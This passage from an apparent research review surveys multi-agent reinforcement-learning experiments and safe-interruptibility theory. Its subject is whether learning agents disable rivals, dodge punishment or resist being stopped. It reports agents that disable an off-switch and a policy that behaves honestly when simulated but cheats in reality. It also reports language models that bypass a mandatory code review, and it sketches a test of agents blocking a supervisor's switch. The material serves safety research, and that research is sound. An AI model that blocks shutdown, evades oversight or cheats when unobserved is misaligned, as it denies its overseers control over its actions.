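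### One armed agent among twelve

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map by tagging them. It harvested sustainably there and collected more apples than the others, which stripped most of the rest of the map.

The armed agent learned to disable the other eleven even though they had no beam and couldn't remove it. They could only compete with it for apples. Such competition is therefore enough to produce disabling, so shooting rivals in the ordinary game doesn't show that an agent has learned to defend itself against them.

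Perolat and colleagues compared maps in which all twelve agents had beams and walls divided the apples into regions. Incomes were more unequal where a region had a single entrance, because one agent could more easily keep the others out. The first agent to learn to do this could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if one region had denser apples than the rest.

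### Later games with fines

Many researchers have since used Harvest, often together with another game, Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing directly. The agents in both games usually have a beam, but its effect varies between studies, and that effect determines whether we can learn anything from a study about agents disabling each other when the reward function has no term for doing so.

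*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the time-out with a fine. When one agent hits another, the agent that fired loses 1 point and the target loses 50. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used the same amounts. In the earlier arithmetic, an agent lost about 4.4 apples to a 25-step time-out, so this fine is more than ten times as large. It also directly trains agents to avoid being hit.

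Such a beam also leaves its target in play and able to keep picking, so it punishes the target without disabling it. Hughes and colleagues gave some agents an extra penalty for earning less than others, a rough model of envy. In Harvest, one such agent among five was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it fined those who took too much. The group lost huge amounts of reward to the fines. The result helps show how punishment can sustain cooperation, but it fails the "no reward term" test.

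A game can also fail the test when firing carries no penalty. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a Harvest map on which each agent's objective is to collect an apple and never be zapped, so evasion is part of the task. The first time an agent is zapped, it receives −1 and loses any reward for an apple it collected earlier.

Other versions, such as the Clean Up game in Melting Pot, a collection of test games for learning agents, kept a beam that only removes agents. According to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), a player hit by the beam in Clean Up is out of the game for 50 steps. Agents that leave the orchard to clean the river risk being hit.

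### Recent results in Harvest

Newer experiments with removal beams confirm that selfish learners use up the apples, but cast doubt on the recovery that followed in the commons game.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine games of this kind so that agents train at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot. Harvest comes with three maps. One is open, one has two rooms that can each be defended by a single agent, and one has rooms with two entrances, which take two agents to defend. A zap sends its target back to a starting point. On the open map, agents rewarded for their own apples reached a return of 67 and left about one apple unpicked on average, while agents rewarded for the group's total reached 420.

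If selfish agents had learned to guard a room as the lone armed agent guarded its territory, they should have done clearly better on the maps with rooms than on the open map, but their returns were nearly the same, at 71 and 69. It's unclear whether they gave up the beam or used it without success, because *SocialJax* measures cooperation by the number of apples left, not the number of shots. An empty spot also has at most a 2.5% chance of regrowing per step, a quarter of the maximum in the commons game, so agents have less opportunity to repair the damage.

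*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) came closer to repeating the original experiment. Ten independent deep Q-learners played Harvest with a time-out beam for 10,000 episodes, and apples were their only reward. The average return per agent peaked near 67 early on and then fell to about 50. Agents at first collected their apples at about step 480 on average, close to the middle of the episode, but this fell to about step 260. The harvest never recovered, whereas in the commons game it had begun to recover around episode 1,500.

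The agents spent more time in time-out than agents in the other versions of the experiment, so they were still using their beams to remove each other, but this did not save the apples. This may be because they could see only five squares in each direction, whereas the agents in the commons game could see twenty squares ahead, which would make an area easier to guard. But the two studies differ in other ways, and neither isolates the cause.

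In the other versions, Wu and Silva added a reward for having a good reputation. Agents lost reputation by taking one of the last apples or by firing at an agent in good standing. Average returns rose above 110 and the agents became more peaceful. Since firing could now directly reduce an agent's reward, only the version without reputation passes the "no reward term" test.

Language models have also played Harvest, without further training. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, putting five copies of each on a map with hidden rules about which apples were worth most. A zap froze its target for 12 steps but didn't transfer any points. The prompt explained this, so the models didn't have to discover what the beam was for. Each team played the same map five times and could take notes between rounds.

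Every team exhausted its orchard in every round. The Claude Opus 5.5 team did best because it inferred that it should wait for apples to regrow, but after a couple of rounds almost all its members concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". These notes describe responding to competition by eating faster. The main results in *OpenSocialJax* measure how long the orchard lasted and how evenly the models shared the rewards, but not how often they fired, so they don't show whether any model tried to remove its rivals.

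None of these newer experiments tested whether agents fired more when apples were scarcer, so the evidence linking scarcity to disabling still comes mainly from the two 2017 studies. That link looks fairly robust, since it appeared both when researchers made apples scarce and when the agents did so themselves. The benefit to the group looks much less robust.

### Firing is not the same as resisting

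These experiments measure little besides disabling. The Gathering results count shots. The commons game results use the average number of agents not in time-out, which falls as agents get better at aiming and rises as they get better at dodging. A drop in this average means that agents are landing more hits, but it doesn't indicate whether they are also getting better at dodging.

Agents might still have fired some of the shots to stop rivals from disabling them. This is plausible because firing back had a higher payoff than doing nothing in Gathering. Confirming it would require comparing how agents act toward armed and unarmed rivals, and the run with one armed agent covers only the unarmed case.

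The designers also gave the agents a way to remove rivals. Firing is one of the eight actions in both games from 2017, so an untrained agent will hit a rival by accident many times and only has to learn when a hit is useful. An agent on a shared computer would first have to discover that some ordinary command, such as one that stops a process, can disable another agent. The games show that agents will learn to use a means of removal they are given when it increases their reward, but not whether they would look for one themselves.

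## How agents respond to a rival that can remove them

An agent can respond to a rival that can remove it from play by evading the rival, taking away something the rival needs to attack, striking first, striking back, or giving way so that the rival gains little by attacking. Researchers have seen agents learn some version of each response, mostly in games built for other purposes. Evasion is the simplest response and the one they have measured least.

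### Evading

Capture the flag seems a likely setting for agents to learn evasion, because players can tag opponents to put them out of play briefly. Two teams spend five minutes trying to take each other's flags. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of 30 agents trained to play it in the video game Quake III Arena. The agents learned from thousands of parallel matches on randomly generated maps, and eventually won more often than strong human players.

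The agents tagged opponents with 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for humans, and responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than the humans. Evasion could explain some of the remaining advantage, but so could navigation or teamwork, and the main results don't include a count of tags avoided.

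The agents' rewards also make their behavior harder to interpret. Wins are too rare to learn from, so each agent converts the game's points into its own internal rewards. An evolutionary process adjusts these conversions by replacing weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. If the points register tags, this process could turn being tagged into a penalty without any designer choosing to. An agent that dodged tags would then be avoiding that penalty, so we would have to inspect the evolved rewards before counting its dodging as evidence that it resists removal.

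*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) has a similar gap. It reports results for 21 games and about 85 test scenarios, in which trained agents meet bots they have never played with. The main score is the trained agents' average return, so in a game with beams, a high score might come from dodging well or just from picking apples quickly.

Researchers could easily get a better measure by counting how many hits an agent takes and how many shots it returns, because the Melting Pot software registers an event whenever one player zaps another. The designers also trained some of their bots by rewarding such events. The same method could produce one bot that zaps everyone in reach and another that wanders harmlessly. If a trained agent kept further away from the first bot than from the second, its evasion would be a response to the threat. The result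 might not hold for other rivals, though, because agents in the benchmark often did well with the partners they had trained with and badly with strangers.

For now, the best sign of learned evasion is still the indirect one from Gathering, where agents that could store more experience fired less.

### Taking away the rival's means

The clearest case of agents learning to take away a rival's tools comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

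An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, each hider gets 1 point per step if all the hiders are hidden and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside the play area. The reward function gives no points for touching an object.

The two teams trained against each other and went through six stages:

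| Stage | What agents learned | Approximate episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb over the walls of the fort | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
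| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

In the ramp defence, hiders remove the ramps before the seekers can use them. They do this in the preparation phase, when no reward is available, so the benefit comes only later. They learned to do this only after the seekers had learned to use ramps, which suggests that it was a response to the threat and not just a by-product of moving things around.

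The hiders' behavior on a simpler map supports this reading. Agents couldn't lock ramps there, so the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and then sealed the doors with boxes. Their movements were quite different from those on the main map, but both strategies kept the ramp away from the seekers.

The surf defence was less successful. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

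Hide-and-seek only partly meets the "no reward term" condition. The hiders received no reward for locking ramps, but they lost a point for every step in which a seeker saw them, and the ramps made it possible for seekers to see them. Being seen also doesn't disable a hider, which can still move, grab and lock objects. The hiders therefore learned to protect their reward rather than their ability to act.

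Baker and colleagues also tried a version somewhat closer to a time-out. Hiders could earn extra points by eating food, but only while all of them were hidden, so being seen interrupted their eating much as a time-out interrupts apple-picking. The hiders ate more once they could build forts, stopped improving when the seekers learned to use ramps, and improved again after learning to defend against ramps. The hiders still received the ordinary penalty for being seen, so we can't tell how much of the defence the food alone would have produced.

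These defences were hard to learn. In the main game, part of the learning system had access to the whole map during training. When the researchers restricted it to what the agents could see and used the same amount of computation, the agents never got past using ramps. With one agent per team and no interior walls, only two of the six stages appeared. So if agents in a small experiment failed to take away a rival's weapon, that would be weak evidence that they had no incentive to.

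### Striking first

One variant of hide-and-seek bears on whether agents will find a way to disable rivals when they aren't given one, which Gathering and Harvest leave open. Three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers. For each pellet a seeker collected, both seekers gained 3 points and the hiders lost the same amount. Only the hiders could move during the first 100 steps of each 200-step episode. For the last 60, they had to stand still while the seekers could collect food.

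After about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box. They also learned to use two boxes so that the seekers couldn't escape. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

The hiders had no beam or other action for removing another agent. They combined pushing, grabbing and locking into a way of disabling the seekers, although the reward had no term for doing so. This is stronger evidence that agents can discover how to disable their rivals than a shot in Gathering is. However, the hiders needed an enormous amount of training, and the seekers were helpless for half of each episode.

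The seekers threatened only the food and couldn't disable the hiders, so this result isn't evidence of self-defence. The hiders had the same motive as the lone armed agent in the commons game.

The researchers found this behaviour by accident while trying to encourage fort building. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of which also appeared while researchers were studying something else. An accidental discovery can show that a behaviour is possible, but it rarely comes with the comparison needed to explain it. A useful comparison here would be a version of the experiment in which trapped seekers could still collect food.

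There is even less evidence about retaliation. Agents in Gathering can benefit from firing back, but that doesn't show that they fired because a rival had hit them. A test for retaliation would compare how often an agent fires at a rival that has just hit it with how often it fires at a rival that hasn't, when both rivals are equally close to the agent and to the apples. None of the studies of these games discussed here makes that comparison.

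### Giving way to a more aggressive agent

An agent may do better by yielding if a fight would do it enough harm. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, six agents split into random pairs, and each pair plays one round of the classic game of Chicken. Each agent sees only its opponent's identity number and chooses "hawk" or "dove". Two doves get 0 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 5, and the dove loses 2. Two hawks lose 10 each.

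It's easy to work out when yielding pays. If the opponent plays hawk with probability p, the average payoffs are

dove: −2p

hawk: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Dove is better when p is above 5/13, or about 38%. If one agent in a pair happens to play hawk more often early in training, the other learns to play dove against it. This increases the first agent's reward for playing hawk, so a small early difference can grow into a fixed pattern in which the first agent plays hawk and the second plays dove.

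Rachum and colleagues say that one agent dominates another if the share of their encounters in which it plays hawk is more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's. The dominant agent doesn't remove or control the other one.

The researchers trained 300 separate populations, which settled into 248 distinct dominance orders. Only 17 of these orders contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The other 231 were rankings from top to bottom.

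This is far from what an independent coin toss for each pair would produce. Six agents form 15 pairs, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. Only 6! = 720 of them, or about 2%, are straight rankings. An agent that yields to one opponent must therefore be more likely to yield to others.

Luck seems to determine which agent ends up at the top. If about 283 populations were each assigned one of the 720 possible rankings at random, we would expect about 234 different rankings, very close to the 231 that the researchers found.

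The differences in aggression within pairs also depended on agents knowing whom they were facing. These differences shrank when the researchers replaced more of the identity numbers with random ones. This is good evidence that agents yielded to particular opponents and hadn't just become timid in general.

The orders could also pass to new agents. When two trained agents joined four untrained ones, typically 80% of the relationships that formed among the four newcomers matched the original order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents enforced their positions by continuing to play hawk, so when a newcomer challenged one of them, each usually lost 10 points.

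Chicken Coop fails the "no reward term" test because its rules deduct 10 points for fighting and 2 for yielding. It shows that agents can learn to yield to a specific threat when yielding loses fewer points. It would be better evidence of how agents respond to being disabled if two agents that fought lost no points but had to sit out the next several rounds.

### Complying with agents that punish

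Another way to avoid attack is to stop doing whatever provokes it. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) describes a berry-picking game in which a berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. Eating a poisonous berry reduces the value of later berries to 1 point, starting 100 steps afterwards. The delay makes it very hard for agents to work out which berry harmed them.

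The researchers therefore added a taboo. An agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour, a mark that only the other agents can see. When one agent hits another with a beam, the target loses 35 points, almost the value of nine berries. The shooter loses 20 points if the target is unmarked, but makes a net gain of 15 if it is marked.

Agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, which had only lost them points. They then got better at punishing marked ones. After that, they ate fewer forbidden berries, so there was less to punish and punishments became rarer. Agents trained without the taboo didn't learn to avoid the poison at all. When the researchers placed trained agents alone in a room with a single berry, those trained with the taboo still avoided it if it was poisonous, even though nobody was there to punish them.

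There is strong evidence that punishment taught agents to comply. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made them learn even faster because it gave them more practice at punishing. But each hit directly deducts 35 points and doesn't remove the agent, so the agents learned to avoid losing points rather than to avoid removal.

The design also makes one form of resistance, fleeing, difficult to learn, because an agent can't see its own mark and so has no direct signal for when to run away from the others. If agents could see their marks, some might learn to eat the forbidden berry and flee. A mark disappears once another agent has punished its bearer, so agents that fled successfully would stay marked longer for each forbidden berry they ate.

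Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied a form of punishment closer to disabling. Their beam freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps without another hit. If the target is hit again while marked, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points. Each agent learns to predict what the group would punish instead of following a fixed rule, and it gets extra reward for punishing accordingly and a penalty for doing otherwise.

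In one game, berries of a given colour grow faster when more of the berries have that colour, so agents benefit from all planting the same one. Groups with the extra reward were better at agreeing on a colour and earned more than groups without it, even though both zapped about the same amount in total. But some groups with the extra reward settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

Zapped agents lose time after the first hit, much as they do in Gathering, so agents may have learned to comply with the group's norm partly to avoid being disabled. But the 10-point penalty for a second hit could also explain their compliance, and none of the main comparisons removes that penalty. Agents also zapped each other to compete for berries, and complying with the norm wouldn't protect them from that.

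Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely an agent was to be zapped given its colour, which indicates what it last planted. The same calculation would measure retaliation if it were used to estimate how likely an agent was to be zapped by another agent it had just zapped.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to test directly whether one learning agent resists being shut down by another. Such an experiment would need a learner that earns reward from a task, a second learner with a switch that stops the first, a way for the first learner to block the switch, and no reward or penalty for pressing or blocking it. A well-known gridworld contains an off-switch that an agent can disable, but it has no second learner.

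The nearest studies each fall short on different conditions:

| Study and response | No reward term | Grows with training, or is missing without the incentive | Fades when being disabled costs nothing | Aimed at the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues: evading tags | Unclear | Not measured | Not tested | Not measured |
| Baker and colleagues: locking ramps | Partly, because being seen costs points | Yes | Not tested | Probably |
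| Baker and colleagues: trapping seekers | Yes | Yes | Not tested | No threat of being disabled |
| Rachum and colleagues: yielding | No | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Köster and colleagues: avoiding forbidden berries | No | Yes | Not tested | Aimed at the cause of punishment |
| Vinitsky and colleagues: following the group's norm | No | Yes | Not tested | Partly |

The third condition is the most serious gap, because no study retrained its agents in a version where being caught or hit carried no penalty. We also can't combine the successes in different rows, because the hiders that trapped their rivals faced no threat of being disabled, and the agents that learned to yield had no way to disarm anyone.

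The missing experiment would take few resources to run in a game like Gathering. With the earlier figures, an agent loses about 4.44 apples when a press of the switch stops it for 25 steps. If blocking the switch takes five steps, the agent gives up about 0.98 apples, so blocking is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of being stopped by more than about 22 percentage points. Agents should then learn to block a switch that the other learner presses often, but not one it rarely presses. They should also stop blocking if researchers retrain them with a switch that does nothing.

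The second learner's reward would also matter. A learner that collects the same apples is just a competitor, but one rewarded for stopping the first learner from stripping a patch bare acts more like a supervisor, which makes blocking more worrying. The berry game already has most of what the supervisor version needs. Researchers could adapt it by replacing the 35-point loss with a time-out, letting agents see their own marks and giving them a shield.

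Successful resistance could also be hard to see because both agents learn. If blocking always works, the second learner will stop trying to press the switch. The first learner then gains nothing by blocking and may stop too, so researchers who measure behaviour only at the end of training could find neither agent touching the switch. They would have to record behaviour throughout training and occasionally introduce a scripted agent that still presses it.

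## How learning agents come to avoid interruptions, their own and each other's

A supervisor who keeps stopping a learner also changes what it learns. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, and it gets more reward for carrying. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to switch the robot off and bring it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owners still want the outdoor work done. Orseau and Armstrong ask how to train an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them.

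A learner is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. A safely interruptible robot would keep going outside, and people could still bring it in when it rained.

### Two update rules

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change to the agent and not to its environment. The button overrides the agent's choice of action for a while, and the learning rule processes the forced action like any other. What the agent learns from this depends on how the rule values the next situation, s′. Here is Q-learning next to Sarsa, another standard method:

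Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in s′ as a′, even if the agent doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent does take. Suppose carrying a box is worth 1, sorting is worth 0.6, a forced stop is worth 0, and nothing after that matters. Q-learning values being outside at 1, because carrying is the best action there, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa values being outside at 0.5, the average of what actually happens there, so the robot stays in and sorts.

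Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including any interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring enough, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, by drawing the next action a′ in each update from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor forced a different action.

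The proof doesn't cover time-outs in Gathering, even though the agents there use Q-learning, because a beam takes the agent off the map instead of overriding its choice of action. No action is worth much during a time-out, so even the highest estimate reflects the loss. A Q-learner could therefore learn to dodge a rival's beam even if it doesn't learn to avoid a supervisor's override.

### The off-switch gridworld

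In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with one learning agent in a small grid. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the freeze by first stepping on a button, which lengthens the route from 8 steps to 12.

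An agent that takes the direct route scores 42 if it gets through and −100 if it freezes, for an average of −29. An agent that presses the button always scores 38. Pressing the button carries no reward or penalty in itself, so the environment meets the "no reward term" condition.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of deep Q-learning, did not. The Rainbow result depended on how the software recorded actions. When the tile overrode a move to the left, the software had to record the action the agent was forced to take, not the one it had chosen. Otherwise, "left" would have seemed to fail half the time, and freezing would have lowered the agent's estimate of that move's value.

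Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict which agents press the button. They trained four kinds of learner in the off-switch grid and in a second grid, where drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

| Learning method | Type | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
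|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the agent's own choice of next action | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which keep whatever policies score best | On-policy | Yes | No |

Whether an agent learns to resist interruption depends on whether its learning method accounts for the difference between the actions it chooses and the actions it ends up taking. If the method ignores this difference, the agent leaves the off-switch alone, but it also fails to learn that whisky will ruin its control over its own movements. A designer who wants the agent to leave the off-switch alone and also avoid whisky has to decide in advance which disturbances count as overrides and which as part of the world.

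Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which a supervisor first simulates the agent's policy and blocks it from acting in reality if it cheats in the simulation. Q-learning kept trying to cheat and getting blocked. Evolution strategies found a policy that did the task honestly in simulation and cheated in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learner is preferable despite its lower score, because its failure makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

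### Language models in the same grid

Two studies from 2026 tested language models in the off-switch grid. Their results are harder to interpret than those of the earlier experiments because the models hadn't trained in the grid.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the grid as text and told them only which symbol they were and which moves they could make. The safety score counts only episodes without an interruption, so an agent that ignores the button and walks straight to the goal scores 42. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3, but this did not reflect any view about interruptions. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile on purpose, and when it froze, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

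The low scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini averaged −18 and GPT-4.1-mini −46. Pressing the button and then reaching the goal would have scored about 38, so these models mostly failed to reach the goal, whether or not they pressed the button.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, explained the grid's layout and mechanics more fully but didn't mention safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took the 12-step route over the button from the first round, so it hadn't learned to do this from being frozen. Its motive is unclear, because interrupted episodes appear to have ended at step zero with a score of 0, before the model could reach the button. If so, the detour lowered its score by four points without any benefit.

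In another condition, Claude received a one-bit warning whenever it stepped on the button and could rewrite its own instructions after every three episodes. After one round, it wrote that the button was "a dangerous hazard" and switched to the direct route. Results for Gemini 3 Flash varied too much to interpret.

Both models behaved more consistently in a written version of the task, where they had to deploy software and a mandatory code review could halt the deployment. With fixed instructions, both set off a warning for bypassing the review in every episode of the final round. Neither did when they received warnings and could rewrite their instructions. This is evidence that direct feedback can stop a model from disabling a safeguard, but the warnings marked the bypass itself as dangerous, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would leave a safeguard alone without being told to.

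### Two cars on a narrow road

When several agents are learning, one can also lose reward when someone interrupts another. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for passing. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars learn from a reward for reaching their destination quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car in front.

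Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Suppose, for illustration, that driving fast earns a reward of 1 per step, driving slowly earns nothing, tailgating carries a penalty of 0.1, and Adam brakes on 30% of steps when there is room. Keeping a safe distance then earns 0.7 per step on average, while tailgating earns 0.9. One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to brake, but Bob's car is too close.

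Nobody has tampered with Adam's controls or ever interrupted Bob's car. Bob's car in effect protects Adam's from interruption, but only because this gets Bob to his destination faster. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could exploit this by timing his braking to teach Bob's car something dangerous.

Giving each car a safely interruptible learning rule wouldn't solve the problem. Such a rule handles only overrides of the car's own actions, and for Bob's car, Adam's braking is an event on the road. The single-agent proofs also assume that the environment follows fixed rules, which it doesn't if it contains other learners. The definition of safe interruptibility doesn't work here either, because it refers to the best policy in a world without interruptions, and with several learners each agent's best policy depends on what the others do.

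### Preserving how agents learn

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement about the final policy and proposed two about the learning process, which together they call dynamic safe interruptibility. First, agents must keep exploring forever, trying every combination of actions in every situation again and again, even as they come to obey nearly all interruptions. Second, given the current situation, action and estimates, how an agent updates its estimates must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

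A learning rule is neutral if its formula doesn't use the probability of interruption and its data don't depend on that probability either, given the situation, the estimates and what every agent did. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its data include the next action, which a supervisor may have forced.

This guarantee is weaker than the single-agent one. Interruptions can still make agents encounter some situations more often than others. If a game has several stable outcomes, interruptions may make the agents more likely to settle on one of them without violating either requirement.

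### A game that independent learners get wrong

A neutral rule is enough for joint action learners that explore forever, but not for independent learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the negative result with a game that has only one situation. It is based on the "penalty game" of Claus and Boutilier, although this version contains no penalty. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a point if they match:

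| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays 0 | 1 each | 0 each |
| A plays 1 | 0 each | 1 each |

A joint action learner keeps a separate estimate for each of the four cells. If a supervisor often forces B to play 1, some cells come up more often, but the reward in each cell stays the same, so the interruptions don't distort the estimates.

An independent learner has one estimate for playing 0 and one for playing 1. A's estimate for 0 therefore depends on how often B happens to play 0. Suppose B currently prefers 1, makes a random choice with probability ε, and has to play 1 with probability θ because of an interruption. The chance that A gets a point for playing 0 is

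(1 − θ) × ε/2

With ε = 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% if θ = 0.9. So A's updates depend on how often the supervisor interrupts B, even though A uses Q-learning.

The consequences can outlast the interruptions. Suppose the supervisor forces A to play 0 and B to play 1, each on 90% of steps. A learns that playing 1 earns a reward, because B nearly always plays 1, and B likewise learns that playing 0 does. When the supervisor stops interfering, A plays 1 and B plays 0, and neither earns a reward until they relearn the game.

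Joint action learners still face part of the problem. A's best move depends on what B will do, and if A predicts this from B's past behaviour, the interruptions affect its prediction even though its estimates are correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would need extending to cover such agents. Joint action learning is also rarely practical in large groups.

### Dropping the interrupted steps

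Independent learners can meet the definition if they discard some of their experience. After each step, every agent receives a signal indicating whether any agent was interrupted, and if so, they all exclude that step from their learning. In the matching game, A would learn only from steps on which B chose freely. On those steps, playing 0 would give A a 10% chance of a point, however often the supervisor intervened. In the car example, Bob's car would ignore every step on which Adam braked. Keeping a safe distance would then earn 1 per step and tailgating 0.9, so the car would have no reason to tailgate.

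Discarding data is generally risky. If a supervisor threw out every step that ended on ice, the agent would learn that it never lands on ice. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem because the decision to interrupt in their model depends on the situation before the step, not on its outcome.

Discarding data also slows learning. If five agents are each interrupted independently on half of all steps, only about 3% of steps are free of interruptions and can be kept. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) raises a different concern, that if switching off learning during an interruption amounts to ending the trial, the agent still collects less reward in total. It proposes instead moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep earning reward as before.

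The main drawback of the remedy is that every agent affected by an interruption must be able to detect it. This is easy to arrange when one laboratory runs all the agents, and an overseer that openly stops other systems could also signal each interruption. It is much harder when the agents have different owners. For example, the owner of a program that locks a competitor out of a shared computer has no reason to signal the interruption.

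### How far the guarantees reach

El Mhamdi and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments. The proofs assume a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and agents that each see the whole situation and keep their estimates in a lookup table. The agents in Gathering see only part of the map and use neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push agents into, and suggest replaying more experience from periods without interruptions. Rainbow's behaviour in the off-switch grid is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one agent in one small environment.

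The proofs also require agents to become obedient very slowly, so that interruptions don't prevent them from exploring. In one schedule that works for both the single-agent and multi-agent results, an agent obeys an interruption at step t with probability

θ = 1 − c/log t

where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still disregard about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Getting this down to 1% would take about 10⁴³ steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the schedule is designed for the worst case, where someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that a faster one may do in practice. But anyone who needs a stop button to work on the first day of training would have to give up the proof.

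Reinforcement learning for language models usually adjusts the policy directly rather than learning Q-values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's analysis is discouraging because it shows that a method that simply looks for the policy with the highest reward has an incentive to get around overrides. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models by reinforcement learning in four of the gridworlds, but not in the off-switch grid.

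An agent that plans ahead poses a further difficulty, because it may avoid places where it expects to be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong describe an environment with two rooms and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first room and earn 0.9 points per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or keep taking an action that leads through the second room and earns 1 point per step, for a total of 2. But if interruptions in the second room force it to take a worthless action at least half the time, the second total falls below 1.75. An agent that predicts the interruptions correctly and maximises its reward will therefore stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

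Orseau and Armstrong proved that one idealised planner can be safely interruptible, in the weaker sense that its average loss approaches zero over time. The planner considers every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, so no real machine could run it. It also plans as if the interruptions will not happen. A practical planner that learned about its own off-switch, or about another agent's, would have to leave that knowledge out of its plans to be safely interruptible in the same way. Orseau and Armstrong note that we would sometimes want an agent to plan for interruptions. For example, an agent that is due to be switched off at two every morning should finish or hand over its work beforehand.

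## Why agents that defer to a stop switch alone may not defer in a group

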